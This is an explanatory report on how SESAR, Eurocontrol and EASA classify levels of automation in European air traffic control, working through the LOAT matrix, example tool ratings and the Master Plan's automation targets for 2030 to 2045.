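# SESAR and Eurocontrol frameworks for automation levels and controller acceptance in air traffic control

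## What controllers do, and who decides how far their work is automated

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart and issue the clearances that pilots follow, such as instructions to climb to a given level, turn to a given heading or slow down. Two European organisations have written most of the schemes for how much of this work a machine may do. Eurocontrol is an intergovernmental body with more than forty member states, and SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research) is the European Union's research programme for air traffic management (ATM). Between them they have produced scales for rating a tool's level of automation, a master plan with dated targets, and questionnaires on whether controllers trust a new tool and can work with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since added its own classes for artificial intelligence.

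The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American study that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines automation as any device or system that does, partly or wholly, something a human operator used to do. *ATM Automation* (2016), guidance from the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, reserves the narrower term "autonomy" for machines that decide independently. It also notes that people stop calling something automation once they are used to it, as happened with thermostats and electric kettles. A radar screen that shows a callsign next to each aircraft would once have been considered automation.

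### Separation, sectors and the two controllers

Separation is the minimum distance, horizontal or vertical, that a controller must keep between aircraft. For traffic under radar between airports, the usual minimum is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Closer to an airport, three nautical miles horizontally is common. Either horizontal or vertical separation is enough, so one airliner may cross directly above another if the vertical minimum is met. When a controller expects two aircraft to have neither, they are in conflict, and the controller changes the path of at least one of them.

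A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with a floor, a ceiling and its own radio frequency. Two controllers usually work a sector together. The executive controller monitors the aircraft in the sector, talks to the pilots and issues clearances. The planning controller agrees with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each flight will cross the boundary, and tries to resolve conflicts before they reach the executive controller. When traffic grows, the centre can split a sector in two, but each split adds a boundary that requires more coordination, so the gain shrinks as sectors get smaller. Once splitting no longer helps much, traffic is limited largely by how much two people can keep track of, which explains a good part of the interest in automation.

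The National Research Council listed what controllers do poorly: noticing rare, unexpected events, seeing what is there when they expected something else, projecting several flight paths in three dimensions and time, and holding intermediate results in memory. But it judged that controllers with accurate, lasting information in front of them solve problems very well, and can clearly outdo a machine when a problem calls for creativity or broader knowledge. It wanted designers to start from that list, and not to install a technology merely because it exists.

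Four tools come up again and again in the European schemes:

- Short-term conflict alert compares radar tracks and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to lose separation, typically a minute or two ahead. It is a safety net, there for the conflict that everyone missed.
- Medium-term conflict detection uses predicted flight paths to find conflicts many minutes ahead, either by raising an alert on its own or when a controller asks what would happen if a certain clearance went out.
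- The arrival manager works out a landing sequence for an airport and shows the controller how each flight should gain or lose time to fit it.
- Data link carries clearances and replies between ground and cockpit as text messages, in place of speech on the radio.

Only the arrival manager comes close to advising controllers what to do, and in most places they may ignore its advice. This is typical of air traffic control tools. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014), an article in a Eurocontrol safety magazine, compared ground and cockpit systems. Most of the air traffic control functions in its small sample gathered or analysed information, while most of the cockpit functions carried out actions. Luca Save, a human factors specialist who led a SESAR project on automation, attributed the difference to the work itself, since pilots operate a machine and automation can take over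 some of their actions, whereas controllers mainly monitor, plan and talk.

### Who can advise, fund, set targets or approve

Eurocontrol mostly advises, and has no general power to approve another organisation's tool. It does research, publishes guidance, and ran the SHAPE project, which produced questionnaires on trust, workload and teamwork between controllers and machines. It also manages traffic flow across the continent on the EU's behalf. It is a service provider too, and its centre at Maastricht controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany.

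The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, Eurocontrol and industry, funds research and the development of new tools. It also maintains the European ATM Master Plan, which sets target dates for levels of automation. Service providers are not legally bound to meet these dates, but the European Commission can require them by regulation to deploy SESAR functions that are ready. The first package of required functions was the Pilot Common Project. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, its requirements included an arrival manager with a longer range and automated help in routing aircraft on the ground.

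EASA drafts the safety rules that the Commission adopts, publishes guidance on how to comply with them, and certifies some ground equipment. National regulators do much of the approving. Each state's regulator, called a "competent authority" in the rules, certifies the service providers in its territory and oversees the changes they make to their systems.

That leaves the service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic control in a given airspace, such as DFS in Germany or DSNA in France. It buys or builds the tool, writes the procedures, trains the controllers and has to show that the change is safe. The Civil Aviation Authority describes the division as one of legal duties, in which the provider must manage the safety of its services and the competent authority must oversee them. A new tool can therefore have SESAR funding and a place in the Master Plan, be well regarded by Eurocontrol,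 and still never enter service because the provider could not show that it was safe. Controllers have no formal vote in any of this, but in practice they have something close to one when a tool only advises, because they can ignore it.

### What a tool can do, what it may do, and who answers for it

Suppose a tool detects that two flights at the same level will converge in eight minutes, and computes that a thousand-foot climb for one of them would solve the problem without creating another. Suppose it can also send the clearance to the cockpit by data link. The tool then has the capability to resolve the conflict. But if its operating rules require the controller to press a key before it sends anything, it has no authority, in the sense of permission to decide or act without another's prior approval. Responsibility, the duty to answer for the result, stays with people. If the climb turns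 out badly, the controller answers for the clearance and the service provider for introducing the tool.

Improving the tool changes only its capability. Even if a provider doubled the accuracy of the computed clearances, the controller would still have to press the key. Removing that key press would transfer authority, and a provider could do that without improving the software.

*Guidance Material*, an annex on automation in a manual for assessing the safety of air traffic systems, argues that the human remains responsible for separation and can only take on that responsibility if they keep the authority to command the operation. To command, they have to be involved, and to be involved, they have to be informed. This reasoning is sensible, but taken strictly it would rule out any machine that clears aircraft without the controller's approval, because the controller would then be responsible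 for decisions they hadn't made.

The annex does allow for exceptions. It recommends that "except in pre-defined situations, automation should never assume command", and that the human should be able to countermand a machine easily when it acts by itself. A transfer of authority planned in advance, in which a machine handles certain flights under certain conditions, is one such pre-defined situation. The hard part is defining which flights and conditions qualify, and who takes over when the conditions no longer hold.

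Authority can also shift from controllers to a tool without anyone approving the change or a safety assessment covering it. The Civil Aviation Authority found in 2016 that air traffic management had automated very little decision-making. But it warned that as workload rises and users grow confident in a system that offers solutions, the system can become the decision maker by proxy, and that this had perhaps already happened. A controller who approves every suggestion within a second still formally has full authority. Only watching controllers use a given tool can show whether this shift is happening.

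### The ten-point scale

The best-known attempt to put such arrangements in order comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing how people control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook that reprints their scale, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or it is not. In the wording that the National Research Council used twenty years later, slightly condensed, the levels run as follows:

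1. The computer gives no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
2. It offers the full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it determines that it should.
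10. It decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the human.

The steps between levels vary greatly in size. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over progressively more of the analysis, but the controller in the example above still chooses the climb and gives the clearance. At level 5, the computer also sends the clearance once the controller agrees.

At level 5, the system clears an aircraft to climb only if the controller approves, whereas at level 6 it does so unless the controller objects. A controller who is busy with another pair of aircraft at that moment therefore consents by default. Under the definition given earlier, authority passes to the machine at level 6 because it no longer needs prior approval. At level 7, the controller cannot veto the clearance and learns of it only after the pilot has received it. From level 8 upward, the controller may not be told at all. It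 is difficult to see how anyone could stay responsible for separation in a sector where aircraft change altitude without notice, so the serious debate about separation concerns levels 4 to 7.

The National Research Council bases the level of automation it would allow for a task on how uncertain and risky the outcome is. For example, when a computer hands a flight over to the next sector, a routine action, the consequences are easy to predict and the risk is low. Transmitting a clearance to an aircraft is also routine, but the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The panel would hold tasks of this second kind to lower levels of automation. This limit has little to do with how capable the software is, because the outcome of even a faultless clearance depends on the crew, the aircraft and the weather.

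The scale described possible levels of automation. Critics complained that it gave designers no help in choosing one, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that it was never meant to. A number from the scale is therefore not a recommendation, even when a later document cites it as one.

### Why one number per tool was too coarse

Real air traffic tools are hard to place on the ten-point scale. Short-term conflict alert continuously monitors every pair of aircraft in the sector without prompting, but it does not suggest what to do. Because the scale is about options and actions, read literally it puts the alert at level 1, where the computer gives no help. According to Save, the original scale was essentially about deciding what to do, and it took a lot of adaptation to cover the gathering and analysis of information.

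The scale has a similar problem with how decisions are carried out. The National Research Council noted that at levels 2 to 4 a controller can either speak the recommended clearance over the radio or relay it by data link with a single input. The scale doesn't distinguish the two, although they are quite different jobs and only the first leaves the controller hearing the pilot's voice. A level 4 tool with one-touch data link is also hard to tell from a level 5 tool. The panel therefore split the scale into three dimensions: acquiring and integrating information, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. It also warned that its levels were qualitative and relative, so averaging them makes no sense.

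Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made it four. Their functions follow a simple account of how a person handles information, and the converging flights show what each one means:

- Information acquisition is getting the data: radar positions, levels, speeds, the flight plan.
- Information analysis is working out what the data imply, here that the two flights will lose separation in eight minutes.
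- Decision and action selection is choosing what to do, a climb for one of them.
- Action implementation is doing it, by voice or by data link.

A designer can set each function at its own level. One tool might analyse automatically and leave the decision entirely to the controller, while another might do no analysis and only transmit what the controller has typed. A single number would hide this difference, including which part of the job has been automated, which matters most to the controller. Parasuraman and his co-authors also went further than the 1978 report by offering their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes human work as well as replacing parts of it.

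Save objected to the old scale on practical as well as theoretical grounds, finding that its two ends hardly occur in complex transport. Almost no task is still fully manual, and functions with no human involvement are difficult to design in an open system, one that outside events can disturb. Driverless metros achieve this, or nearly, because their builders seal the track and put doors along the platforms, but even there somebody monitors from a control room. A tram in street traffic normally keeps its driver, and airspace is more like the street than a sealed track. Nearly all the functions of interest therefore fall in the middle of the scale, where a single number is worst at distinguishing between them.

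SESAR built its own matrix, the Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT), on the four functions. The Civil Aviation Authority, which reproduces it, questions how long any such scheme will last, because isolating one function and giving it a level becomes less realistic as systems share more data and depend on each other more closely. It adds that a level gives no guidance on how to fit the technology to the people who use it. Both are fair reasons to treat classification as only a first step.

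### The order of the work

A service provider with a new tool would sensibly start by classifying it, function by function, and then check what level the Master Plan expects such tools to reach and by when. Next it has to choose a level for its own airspace, which may well be lower than the tool's maximum. It then has to assess how far controllers trust the tool, how it affects their workload, awareness of the traffic and teamwork, and whether they actually use it. Approval follows, and EASA's levels apply at that stage to tools that rely on artificial intelligence. The provider can hand over authority to the tool only after approval, preferably starting with the most routine flights, as the Maastricht centre is doing. Before the first of those flights, it also needs a worked-out procedure for returning control to the controllers.

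## Classifying a tool with SESAR's automation matrix

A rating in SESAR's Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT) consists of a letter and a number. The letter identifies one of four cognitive functions, from A for acquiring information to D for implementing an action, and the number shows how much of that function the machine performs. For example, a tool that proposes a climb but leaves the controller free to come up with other options is rated C2 for decision support. If the same tool can also transmit the clearance, it needs a second rating under D.

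### Project 16.05.01 and its 26 examples

LOAT came out of SESAR project 16.05.01. The Italian service provider ENAV managed the project, and the partners included Eurocontrol, Airbus, the electronics company Thales and the German and Spanish service providers. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *16.05.01 Final Project Report*, the aim was to find automation problems that could block parts of SESAR's plans and to write guidance on dealing with them. The team wanted to compare things as different as an automatic brake and a landing sequence, but the ten-point scale dealt mainly with decisions, so they wrote a new one. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *16.05 Final Project Report*, they delivered the framework in October 2011 and the final guidance in February 2013.

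The matrix is intended for human factors specialists on development projects, preferably at an early stage, while the level of automation is still undecided. The project did not contribute directly to standards or to the Master Plan. The Master Plan has its own scale, which SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* matches to EASA's AI levels. Readers therefore need to know which scale a level number comes from to interpret it.

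*Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2013; HP stands for human performance) describes the 26 automated functions that the project analysed, nine from the cockpit and seventeen from the ground. To be included, a function had to change how people work with the machine, so more accurate radar tracking alone did not count. It also had to matter for air traffic management and be reasonably new, which ruled out the standard version of short-term conflict alert because it had been in use for more than ten years.

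The choice of tools depended heavily on which documents the team could get. Partners knew their own tools well, but confidentiality and commercial concerns made other companies' tools hard to study. Save and colleagues admit that the sample is "inevitably biased by the uneven availability of the documentation". Airbus was the only airborne partner. En-route functions dominate the sample, and few functions cover the airport surface.

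*Not all or nothing, not all the same* reports that the final matrix was developed from theory and an analysis of these same 26 functions, so it is not surprising that they fit it. Save and his co-authors also claim that the taxonomy applies in any domain where automation takes place, which 26 aviation examples cannot establish.

### The four columns

Level 0 always means the human does the task unaided. Level 1 covers aids that don't use software, such as the paper flight strips controllers use to compare aircraft and plan ahead. Automation proper starts at level 2. Columns C and D have more levels than the others because the team needed finer distinctions for decisions and actions.

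| Level | A. Information acquisition | B. Information analysis | C. Decision and action selection | D. Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human gathers information without a tool | The human analyses it mentally | The human thinks of the options and chooses | The human does everything by hand |
| 1 | Paper or another non-digital aid helps | Paper or another non-digital aid helps | Paper or another non-digital aid helps | A mechanical tool without software helps |
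| 2 | The system helps gather information; the human filters and highlights it | The system helps with analysis when the user asks | The system proposes one or more options; the human may pick one or think of another | The system guides an action or does part of it; the human starts each action and keeps full control |
| 3 | The system also combines sources and filters or highlights according to the user's settings | As B2, and the system raises an alert if the result needs attention | The system proposes; the human may only pick a proposal or ask for new ones | The human starts a sequence and the system runs it; the human can change or stop it |
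| 4 | The system filters by the designers' criteria, which the user can see | The system analyses by parameters the user set beforehand, and raises alerts | The system decides and informs the human | The human starts a sequence and the system runs it; the human can watch and stop it |
| 5 | As A4, but the user cannot see the criteria | As B4, but the designers set the parameters | The system decides and informs the human only on request | The system starts and runs the sequence; the human can watch, change or stop it |
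| 6 | | | The system decides without informing the human | The system starts and runs the sequence; the human can watch and stop it |
| 7 | | | | As D6, but the human can watch only part of it and has few chances to stop it |
| 8 | | | | As D6, but the human can neither watch nor stop it until it ends |

Level numbers cannot be compared across columns. B5, the highest level in its column, describes an alert that a controller can look at and dismiss, while the machine already acts without a prompt at D5, three levels below the top of its column.

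The conflict alert, which fitted the ten-point scale badly, does fit the matrix. Save and colleagues rate an advanced version of the alert A5 and B5, with nothing in C or D.

### Where authority moves

If the tool offers two solutions for the converging flights described earlier, a climb for one or a right turn for the other, a controller at C2 may pick either, or ignore both and descend one of the aircraft instead. At C3 the controller still chooses, but only from the tool's list, so the descent is available only if the tool proposes it. Software alone can hardly enforce this limit, because the controller can still give other instructions by radio. A C3 rating therefore usually implies a rule about what the controller may say as well as a design for the screen.

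At C4 the tool chooses the climb and tells the controller, but does not show the alternatives it rejected. This alone does not transfer authority, because column C covers only who makes the choice. If the controller has to read the clearance out over the radio, the aircraft will not climb until a human acts. In column D, the human starts every action up to D4, and the machine does from D5. Authority has passed to the machine when a function reaches both C4 and D5.

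This also explains the matrix's note that C5 and C6 always go with at least D5. At C6 the system does not tell the controller what it has decided, and at C5 it does so only if asked. A controller cannot be relied on to start an action they may not know about, so the system has to start it. D5 and D6 can also go with C4, because a system can act by itself and still announce every decision.

At D6 a controller can follow the machine's whole sequence of actions and stop it at any time, but at D7 the controller can see only part of the sequence and has limited opportunities to intervene. None of the project's examples goes beyond D6.

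In column D, a higher number does not always mean the human has less control over an action in progress. The human can change a running sequence at D3 and D5 but not at D4. The ranking depends more on who starts the action.

The column also has no step for a veto before the action begins, which was level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A tool that displays a clearance for fifteen seconds and then sends it unless the controller objects would get much the same rating as one that sends it at once. The difference is large for a data link message, because once it has reached the cockpit the controller cannot take it back and can only send a replacement clearance. A provider using LOAT should record any veto period next to the rating.

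### Rating a function before and after

Save and colleagues filled in a template for each function. Reduced to what a service provider needs, their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the tool into functions, each of which does one thing for one kind of user.
2. Write down who does the task now, with which aids, and who will do it once the function is in service.
3. Rate all four columns for both situations. Mark a column as not applicable if the function has nothing to do with it.
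4. Compare the two sets of ratings and look for thresholds crossed, above all C2 to C3, C3 to C4, D4 to D5 and D6 to D7.

The template also has fields for changes in roles and responsibilities, the human performance problems the function should reduce, and those it leaves in place. The last two fields matter because a rating does not show whether the change is good.

"Not applicable" and level 0 are different ratings. D0 means a human carries out the action by hand. A tool that produces next week's staffing plan may have no action to rate in column D.

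### The collision-avoidance manoeuvre

The project's clearest example is a cockpit tool, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. When another aircraft gets dangerously close, TCAS gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend at a certain rate.

Pilots used to fly these advisories by hand. They had to disconnect the autopilot, switch off the flight director (a display that shows which attitude to fly), and pitch the aircraft up or down until its vertical speed matched the one on the indicator. Crews rarely fly this way, and they had to do it under great stress. Save and colleagues cite cases in service where pilots reacted poorly, which led to excessive altitude deviations, cabin injuries and poor communication with air traffic control. Airbus therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot, which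 now flies the manoeuvre if it is engaged when an advisory comes. Aircraft with this function have been in service since November 2009.

The function to rate is flying the avoidance manoeuvre. Column C stays at C4, because TCAS still chooses the manoeuvre and informs the crew, as it did before the change. Save's *Not all or nothing, not all the same* moves column D from D2 to D6. At D2, the pilots flew the manoeuvre with guidance from the indicator. Now the autopilot starts and flies it, and the crew can watch all of it and disconnect at any moment. D6 fits better than D5 because disconnecting stops the automated sequence rather than changing it, and the crew then fly the advisory by hand as before.

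The earlier rating by Save and colleagues starts at D1. D1 is for mechanical tools without software, but TCAS computes the vertical speed target, so D2 looks right. They also add B5 after the change, because the system now checks the aircraft's position continuously and corrects the manoeuvre.

By the thresholds above, this is a transfer of authority, because the machine's decision no longer needs a pilot to carry it out. The transfer is limited to a situation defined in advance, with an advisory active and the autopilot engaged. The crew are still responsible for executing the advisory. Controllers should see no difference in what the aircraft does.

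Save collected misreadings of the change by people who were not on the flight deck, such as that the pilot is "no longer in the loop" or that the new function had eliminated the risk of pilot error. He objects that the crew still have to monitor the manoeuvre, talk to air traffic control and act when TCAS announces that the conflict is over. That is true, but his conclusion that they remain in the loop just as before seems a bit generous, because watching a manoeuvre is a different job from flying it. The project's own template also lists loss of skill and excessive trust among the problems the design does not remove.

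### Two ground tools

The Speed and Route Advisor (SARA) is a tool for flights arriving at Amsterdam Schiphol. Its developers included Boeing, the airline KLM, Eurocontrol and the Maastricht centre. Once the landing plan is stable, SARA compares when a flight should cross a fix on its way to the airport with when it is likely to get there. If the two times differ by more than thirty seconds, SARA searches for a speed and route that would close the gap and shows the result to the controller. In one example, a flight is two minutes early, so SARA adds a waypoint to lengthen its route. The controller passes the instruction to the pilot by radio.

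In Save and colleagues' grid, analysis rises from B0 to B5 and decisions from C0 to C4. Action stays at D0 because the controller still speaks to the pilot as before. Their explanatory text differs from the grid in two places. It rates analysis before the change at B2 rather than B0, because controllers already had speed vectors and medium-term conflict detection on their screens. B2 seems more accurate. The text also rates decisions after the change at C3 rather than C4.

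The rating depends on what controllers may do with SARA's advice. If they must pass it on to the pilot, SARA makes the decision and the rating is C4. If they may reject it and wait for another solution, the rating is C3, and the text does mention that SARA recalculates when a controller or an aircraft does not follow the advice. If they may give the pilot a speed of their own choosing, the rating is C2. The software would be the same in all three cases, so a provider has to settle the operating rules before it can rate the tool, and must rate it again if it changes them.

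SARA also shows that a tool can change controllers' work without changing its rating. Column D stayed at 0, yet controllers in the trials spent less time on the radio and on system inputs and more on mental work such as keeping track of the traffic. Their situation awareness was lower than in normal operation. The evaluators considered this acceptable because the tool and the way of working were new. That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but confirming it would take a later trial with experienced users.

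The other tool, Enhanced Task Load Monitoring, helps to decide how to divide an airspace into sectors. Before it, a supervisor chose the sector configuration from traffic data and experience. With it, a new "complexity manager" presses a button and gets a ranked list of configurations that balance the expected workload. Save and colleagues rate the change as follows:

- Acquisition goes from A0 to A5. The tool combines data from several sources and does not show them to the user.
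- Analysis goes from B0 to B2. The tool works when the user asks and raises no alerts, which would make it B3.
- Decision goes from C0 to C2. The user can take an option from the list, or impose a different configuration.
- Action is not applicable.

In column C this is a modest advisory tool that transfers no authority, but it carries a risk in column A. If the tool fails, the complexity manager will lack the information needed to choose a configuration, because the tool showed only its own analysis. Save and colleagues expect that even a manager who found the data elsewhere would probably be too used to the tool to find the best configuration. A provider that looked only for transfers of authority would miss this dependence.

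### Cockpit tools and ground tools

Some tools in the sample have several functions with different ratings, so the project's overview has 29 rows, nine for the cockpit and twenty for the ground. The two groups differ most in column D, which covers carrying out actions. Five of the nine cockpit functions support this, three of them at D6, compared with only two of the twenty ground functions. There is a similar gap in column C, which covers decisions. The cockpit functions rated in this column range from C4 to C6, while nine of the ten rated ground functions are at C2 and the other, SARA, is at C4.

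Ground tools most often support analysis. In Save and colleagues' table, fifteen of the twenty ground functions do so, and column B is empty for the other five. Their text slightly overstates this by saying that all but one support analysis.

The sample is small, and one manufacturer supplied most of what the team knew about cockpits, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. The overall pattern is more credible because it fits how the two jobs differ. Save adds in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* that the ground functions for decisions were also generally less mature. The cockpit tended to lag in handling information. For instance, the TCAS traffic display is too limited for pilots to use it to keep themselves separated from other aircraft. The common belief that aircraft are more automated than control centres therefore holds for columns C and D, but much less for A and B.

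The one ground function at D6 existed only in a simulator. It was part of Future Air-Ground Integration (FAGI), a project by the German aerospace research centre DLR to let some aircraft fly continuous descents, which save fuel and reduce noise, among ordinary traffic. Before a suitably equipped aircraft began its descent, its flight management computer and the arrival manager on the ground agreed by data link on a time for passing a merging point less than six miles from the runway. The aircraft then flew its own profile to meet that time. In the final trials, in November 2009, 30% of the aircraft were equipped, and controllers guided the rest by radio as usual.

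Controllers could move conventional flights up or down the landing sequence, but not negotiated flights, whose times were fixed. They could still take a negotiated flight back and guide it like any other, which the project called "degradation". This matches the definition of D6, where the human can stop an automated sequence of actions but cannot change it.

Controllers complained that they lost track of the equipped aircraft because they hardly had to talk to the pilots. They proposed a reporting line, a point on the approach where pilots would have to call in. The line served as a reminder and marked the last chance for controllers to take back control of the flight. The most automated ground function in the sample therefore needed an extra radio call to keep controllers aware of what it was doing, even though it applied to a predefined group of flights and let them regain control.

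### How ratings go wrong

Although providers buy whole products, each function of a product needs its own rating, as Airbus's Brake to Vacate shows. The system helps a landing aircraft slow down in time for a chosen runway exit. Save and colleagues rate its exit selection B2, in addition to its support for acquiring information, and its warning of a runway overrun B5. They rate the protection against an overrun C4 and D6, and the automatic braking C6 and D6. A single rating for Brake to Vacate would describe either a calculation made on request or braking applied without explanation, depending on which function the rater had in mind.

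The columns also overlap. Save and his co-authors acknowledge this and note that levels C4 and D2 can be related. When TCAS is used without the autopilot, the same mark on the vertical speed indicator shows the system's decision and guides the pilot in carrying it out. Similarly, in FAGI a countdown appeared on the controller's screen thirty seconds before an aircraft should turn towards the final approach. The project rated this D2, as guidance for an action, but it could equally be seen as a decision about when to turn and placed in column C, where most of the arrival managers' functions ended up. Rating such functions in both columns, with a sentence explaining each rating, avoids implying that the boundary is clear.

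Trained raters were inconsistent even within a single column. PERSEO, a tool for planning sector configurations further ahead, is rated C3 in its grid but C2 in the explanation below it. By the definitions it is C2, because the supervisor can enter a configuration that the tool did not propose. The two ratings are only one level apart, but at C3 the human can no longer add an option. An airborne function that keeps a set time interval behind another aircraft is rated C3 in its own template but has no decision rating in the overview. With SARA, that makes three inconsistencies in a fairly small collection. A provider could catch many of these by having two people, one of them a controller who will use the function, rate it separately and then discuss where they differ.

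Some of the level names can lead readers to make the same mistake Save found with TCAS, which is to assume that a high level means no human is involved. A5 and B5 are both called "full automation support", but they can describe a screen and an alert that are useless unless a person looks at them. At C6 the human isn't told about a decision but may well be able to stop the action that follows. Only D8 excludes the human from an action entirely, and only until the sequence ends.

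LOAT is harder to apply when the level of automation changes during operation. It gives each function one rating before a tool is introduced and one after, but the division of work in FAGI depended on the aircraft's equipment and on whether a controller had taken the flight back. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a later scheme designed to be compatible with LOAT, includes plans for a compact version for tasks that shift between people and machines as a situation develops. The practical solution with LOAT itself is to rate each condition separately: the equipped flight under its negotiated time, the same flight after the controller has taken it back, and the conventional flight.

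## Reading the Master Plan's levels and dates

A LOAT rating applies to one function under one set of conditions. The levels in the European ATM Master Plan are much coarser, because they apply to air traffic management across the continent. The current edition, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), targets level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. The 2020 edition defined the same level numbers differently, so a service provider that finds "level 2" in a project document should check which edition the document uses.

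### How a level gets a date

The Master Plan is a response to growing air traffic. Europe had nearly 11 million flights in 2019, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects about 16 million in 2050, plus drones and high-altitude aircraft. Splitting sectors further will not absorb that growth, so the plan relies on each controller handling more flights with more help from automation.

The plan's 2035 date for level 2 deserves more confidence than its 2045 date for level 4. Up to 2035, the plan consists of ten "strategic deployment objectives", one of them for increased automation support, which build on 137 solutions that SESAR considers ready to deploy. Reaching level 2 is therefore largely a matter of buying and installing existing technology. The 2045 date is a research ambition, because level 4 needs control-room platforms that nobody has built yet. SESAR's research priorities are meant to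 produce them, and the joint undertaking wants "significant progress" by 2030 on platforms designed for level 2 and above.

Member states and industry endorse the plan through the joint undertaking's governing board, which SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Why this update and what are the key changes?* describes as a signal of commitment. The document also ties the ten objectives to the investment plans that service providers draw up under the EU's performance and charging scheme. This gives some financial weight to the 2035 targets, but not to the automation levels themselves.

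The dates are tighter than they look because control centres have typically renewed their core systems in major upgrades every ten to twenty years. A centre that installs a new system in 2032 might not replace it before 2045, so it would have to buy one that can later support level 4, or miss the date for level 4. Partly for this reason, SESAR wants centres to move to cloud-based services that they can update individually.

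### The 2020 scale

The 2020 edition came out in December 2019 and introduced a scale from 0 to 5. SESAR Joint Undertaking modelled it on the scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. In condensed form, the levels were:

- Level 0, low automation: the machine helps to gather and analyse information.
- Level 1, decision support: it also helps to select actions for some tasks.
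- Level 2, task execution support: it also helps to carry out actions for some tasks, but a human starts every action.
- Level 3, conditional automation: it supports most tasks and may start actions itself for some of them.
- Level 4, high automation: it supports all tasks and may start actions for most of them.
- Level 5, full automation: it performs every task in all conditions, without a human operator.

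In the Master Plan, only a human can start an action up to level 2, but the machine may start one from level 3 upward. The equivalent change in LOAT is between D4 and D5.

Above that line, the 2020 scale considered how many tasks were automated but not how those tasks differed. A machine that hands flights over to the next sector and one that clears aircraft to climb both start actions "for some tasks", although the National Research Council would have limited the second to a lower level of automation because its outcome is less certain. The scale also didn't account for automation limited to certain flights or conditions.

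The edition gave an expected automation level for each of the plan's four phases, A to D. By 2040, Phase D was to deliver a fully scalable system that could handle crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### The 2025 scale and its four human roles

The 2025 edition has five levels, 0 to 4, and names a human role for each level from 1 upwards. It also rates how much authority the human operator keeps and gives the EASA AI level that applies if the automation relies on artificial intelligence.

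| Level and human role | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | Can the human override? | Human authority | EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation (no role named) | The human, from information the machine has prepared | The human | The human, with or without support | There is no machine decision to override | Full | 1A |
| 1, decision support: enhanced decision-maker | The machine, with several options or a range of workable solutions | The human | The human, with or without support | There is no machine decision to override | Full | 1B |
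| 2, resolution support: director | The machine, with the solution it calculates to be best | The human, who approves it or substitutes another | The machine, "when due and if safe" | Yes, by rejecting or changing the proposal | Full | 2A |
| 3, conditional automation: supervisor | The machine | The machine | The machine | Yes, and the human also chooses which tasks the machine gets | Partial | 2B |
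| 4, confined automation: safeguarder | The machine | The machine, within a predefined scope | The machine, silently | Yes, but any intervention returns the system to level 3 | Limited | 3A |

For the two converging flights from the first section, the controller at level 1 sees which altitudes and headings would keep the aircraft apart, picks one and issues the clearance. At level 2, the machine recommends the thousand-foot climb. The controller can approve it or descend the other aircraft instead, and the machine carries out that choice. At level 3, the machine selects the climb and sends it, while the controller watches and can overrule it. At level 4, the machine selects and sends the climb without telling the controller.

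At level 2, an approved clearance may never be sent, which the term "director" obscures. The controller approves the climb, but the machine transmits the clearance when it is due, perhaps three minutes later, and only if the climb still appears safe. If the machine withholds the clearance, the controller may go on believing that the conflict is solved. A provider building a level 2 tool would need an alert for this case, which the plan does not require.

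Under this report's definition, authority passes to the machine at level 3. The controller still has considerable control, because SESAR lets them decide which aircraft the machine should guide. Level 4 is the plan's version of a transfer of authority planned in advance, because the controller on duty works within a boundary set beforehand.

The plan describes the safeguarder's job in two inconsistent ways. In its table of levels, the machine asks for human supervision when it is outside its scope, which implies that it needs none inside. In its list of roles, the system operates "fully autonomously under the supervision of the human". A controller needs to know which is meant, because it determines whether they should watch those flights or may give their full attention to others. The word "silently" suggests the first reading. It also puts level 4 near C5 or C6 in LOAT, depending on whether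 the controller can ask what the machine has decided.

The Master Plan's levels are easy to match to EASA's, but only for automation that uses AI. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects that simple tasks can reach high automation levels without AI, and a conventional rule-based program at level 4 would have no EASA AI level. EASA's sixth class, 3B, has no counterpart in the plan. The requirements for a tool in each class are a matter for the approval stage.

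### What the three dates promise

Europe is already at Level 0, so reaching it by 2030 would not be an advance. According to the plan, in 2025 machines widely help to gather and analyse information, controllers get limited support from tools that detect and resolve conflicts, and controllers deliver most clearances by voice. In en-route airspace they can send simple clearances by data link, but pilots cannot load these directly into the aircraft's systems.

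The joint undertaking expects machine learning to be introduced gradually by 2030, for example in managing traffic flows and supporting air traffic control, while the level stays at 0. More AI does not by itself mean a higher level. A learned model that predicts where an aircraft will be in ten minutes only improves the information, however sophisticated the model is.

The 2035 target is a big step of two levels in five years. SESAR expects to reach it with tools that include automatic speech recognition, attention guidance (which directs the controller's eyes to what matters), flexible sector teams and better prediction of flight paths to find and resolve conflicts early. SESAR also relies on the second phase of trajectory-based operations, in which aircraft and ground systems share one agreed flight path. Most of the listed tools improve information and analysis. Under the plan's definition,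 level 2 requires a machine that proposes the best solution and carries it out once the controller agrees. A centre could therefore install speech recognition and attention guidance and remain at level 0.

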